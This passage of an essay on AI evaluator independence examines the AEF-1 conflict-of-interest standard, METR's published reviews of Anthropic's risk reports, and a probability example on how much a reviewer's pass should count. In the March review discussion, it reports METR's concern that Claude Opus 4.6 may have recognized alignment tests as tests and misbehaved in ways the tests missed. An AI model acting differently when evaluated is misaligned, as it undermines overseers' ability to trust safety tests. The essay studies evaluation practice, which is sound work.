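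Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars control by the developer but doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the example illustrates a gap in the rule without proving a breach of independence. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for their treatment guidelines, under which a panelist with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can take part but can't vote on the affected recommendations. AEF-1 already mentions competitors in its questions about shares and jobs, so the Forum could extend the rule on control by adding a few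 words.

AEF-1's provision on relatives seems to cover shares owned directly by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependent. Andy's sister is none of these, so the specific question would not cover her shares. Any list of relatives needs a limit, and few evaluators know what all their distant relatives own. The form could ask evaluators about shares they know are owned by close relatives or members of their household.

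A form can't measure an evaluator's fear of not being invited back, but it can include a factual question, such as whether the evaluator is seeking further access from the developer and how much of its planned work depends on getting it. Readers would then know how much the evaluator had to lose, though not whether the fear changed the report.

In the invented case, the father would gain from a favorable report and pays the evaluator through his charity. Section 2.2 wouldn't cover this, because he isn't the developer. An evaluator could ask every donor who provides more than, say, 10% of its income about holdings in AI companies, and publish the answer or the donor's refusal to answer.

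Bak-Coleman also criticized how the Forum wrote the standard. It is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the leading medical editors' group is about one. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references concern AI, and about a third are to the writers' own work. He found that it didn't use the long literature on conflicts of interest, in which a look-back period is routine. AEF-1 also covers access and transparency, so its length isn't necessarily a flaw, but the Forum could have taken better questions about past jobs from medicine.

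Bak-Coleman reports only one response: after his first post, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. As of December 5, the Forum didn't appear to have answered the objections in his second post, published two days earlier. In its September letter, the Forum had already conceded that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluators effective.

### METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic

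AEF-1 helps a reader find ties, but judging whether a tie affected a review requires reading the review closely. METR published unusually full details of one such review in May 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February argument that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development.

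Anthropic's models had outgrown most of the company's tests of how well they work on their own, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

METR found several problems with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." All 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. A 40% chance would be alarming in an argument that the risk is very low. One table's heading also described capabilities "that we don't expect to see," which may have encouraged employees to give reassuring answers.

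Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up in the same way with people who had given reassuring answers. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered that the model fell short. An accurate report would have stated that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer directly.

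The survey was also narrower than Anthropic's conclusion, which covered research in every field. Employees judged only whether the model could do AI research at Anthropic. The company treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. METR also pointed out that AI could be dangerous without completely replacing researchers. If AI systems ran all the experiments and did all the engineering, progress could speed up enormously while people still set the overall direction.

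METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so. Without this evidence, METR would have demanded much more information and might have rated some of the problems as critical.

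Months of public use are good evidence that releasing Opus 4.6 turned out fine, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement therefore supports the conclusion but not the way Anthropic reached it. In a case like this, a developer could truthfully quote the reviewer's agreement and give the impression that its own evidence had passed the review.

METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review on April 27 and later published both. The original covers the risk report as Anthropic first wrote it. The updated version allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, so it leaves out the criticism of the miscounted survey answer and one minor issue. Someone who read only the updated summary would read that METR had no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR recommends reading the original, and that is good advice for any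 review with two versions.

The two published versions don't show whether METR softened anything during the weeks when it sent Anthropic a list of disagreements, on March 25, and a draft, on April 14. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to conceal.

### METR's record from October 2025 to November 2026

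The May review is one of several that METR has published about Anthropic's risk reports.

| Date | What METR reviewed | Main points |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models | Anthropic's stated reasons justified its redactions, on balance |
| March 2026 | The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The risk was very low but not negligible, and several supporting claims were weak |
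| May 2026 | The February report's section on automated research | The risk was very low, but Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this |
| October 2026 | The August report's section on misalignment | METR did a lightweight review from the internal report alone, and Anthropic removed nothing |
| November 2026 | The August report's section on automated research | The risk was low, but models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

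*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on, but could not publish the answers. Readers therefore had to take part of the basis for METR's review on trust.

The March review resembles the one in May. METR worried that Opus 4.6 might have recognized Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, which would make good behavior in them less reassuring. It also knew of some minor misbehavior that those tests had missed. It still agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR again published two versions and recommended the original.

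This record is good evidence that METR will publish criticism of Anthropic even when Anthropic has a veto, and that Anthropic will allow it. METR criticized specific survey questions and corrected a count that had made Anthropic's case look stronger. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic could easily have left these points out.

But in March, May and November METR also agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic was right each time, but a reviewer that felt free to criticize the argument and not the conclusion would have produced the same record. The conclusion matters most to a release, so Anthropic can accept "very low risk, weak survey" far more easily than "too dangerous to release." METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships with developers influenced some smaller decisions in another project, but that doesn't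 show whether it would influence a large one.

Anthropic's own ratings make it harder to judge whether a review has lost candor. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low in August 2026. When a developer openly raises its own risk estimates, a candid reviewer has less to contradict. METR came closest to contradicting one of Anthropic's conclusions with its November finding about the warning threshold, but that finding concerned whether models had crossed the threshold, not how much danger they posed.

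In a better test, a second evaluator that doesn't depend on Anthropic's cooperation would rate the risk from the same private evidence. If its ratings were regularly higher than METR's, METR's independence would look doubtful, although a difference in expertise could also explain the gap. No one has published such a comparison. Until someone does, readers have good reason to rely on METR's specific criticisms and somewhat less reason to rely on its agreement with Anthropic.

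### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

A probability example can show why criticism and agreement from the same reviewer deserve different weight. Suppose that half of 200 AI systems are safe and half are unsafe. A candid reviewer passes 90% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones. A dependent reviewer, who wants to keep the developer happy, passes 98% of the safe systems and 70% of the unsafe ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for AI reviewers.

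| | Candid reviewer | Dependent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass, out of 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Unsafe systems that pass, out of 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Chance that a system is safe after a pass | 90 ÷ 110 = 82% | 98 ÷ 168 = 58% |
| Chance that a system is unsafe after a fail | 80 ÷ 90 = 89% | 30 ÷ 32 = 94% |

A pass from the candid reviewer raises the chance that a system is safe from 50% to 82%. A pass from the dependent reviewer raises it only to 58%, because that reviewer passes most systems, whether safe or unsafe. But a fail from the dependent reviewer is slightly stronger evidence that a system is unsafe than a fail from the candid reviewer, because the dependent reviewer rarely fails a safe system.

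Often a reader can't tell which kind of reviewer wrote a report. If the two kinds are equally likely, safe systems pass 94% of the time on average and unsafe ones 45%, so a pass raises the chance that a system is safe to about 68%. The reader can move that figure toward 82% or 58% by finding out who paid, who chose the reviewer and who controlled the text.

A developer can also make a candid reviewer's pass less informative by choosing which reports to publish. Suppose it quietly hires three candid reviewers, whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes one passing report if it gets any. An unsafe system then has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass, and a safe system is almost certain to get one. A reader who knows this should put the chance of safety at about 67% after seeing the published pass, even though every reviewer was candid. The number of reviews a developer commissioned therefore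 matters, as well as who wrote the one it published.

A second opinion helps most when it comes from a reviewer without the same tie to the developer. If the dependent reviewer and the candid one both pass a system, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that it is safe rises to 86%. If two dependent reviewers both pass it, the chance rises only to 66%, and to less than that if both fear losing the same developer's cooperation.

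Real reviews are rarely a simple pass or fail, but the same reasoning applies to individual findings. If METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill, its criticism of the survey is more convincing and its agreement that the risk was very low is less so. The reverse would be true of a reviewer who would gain from the developer's failure, such as one owned by a competitor.
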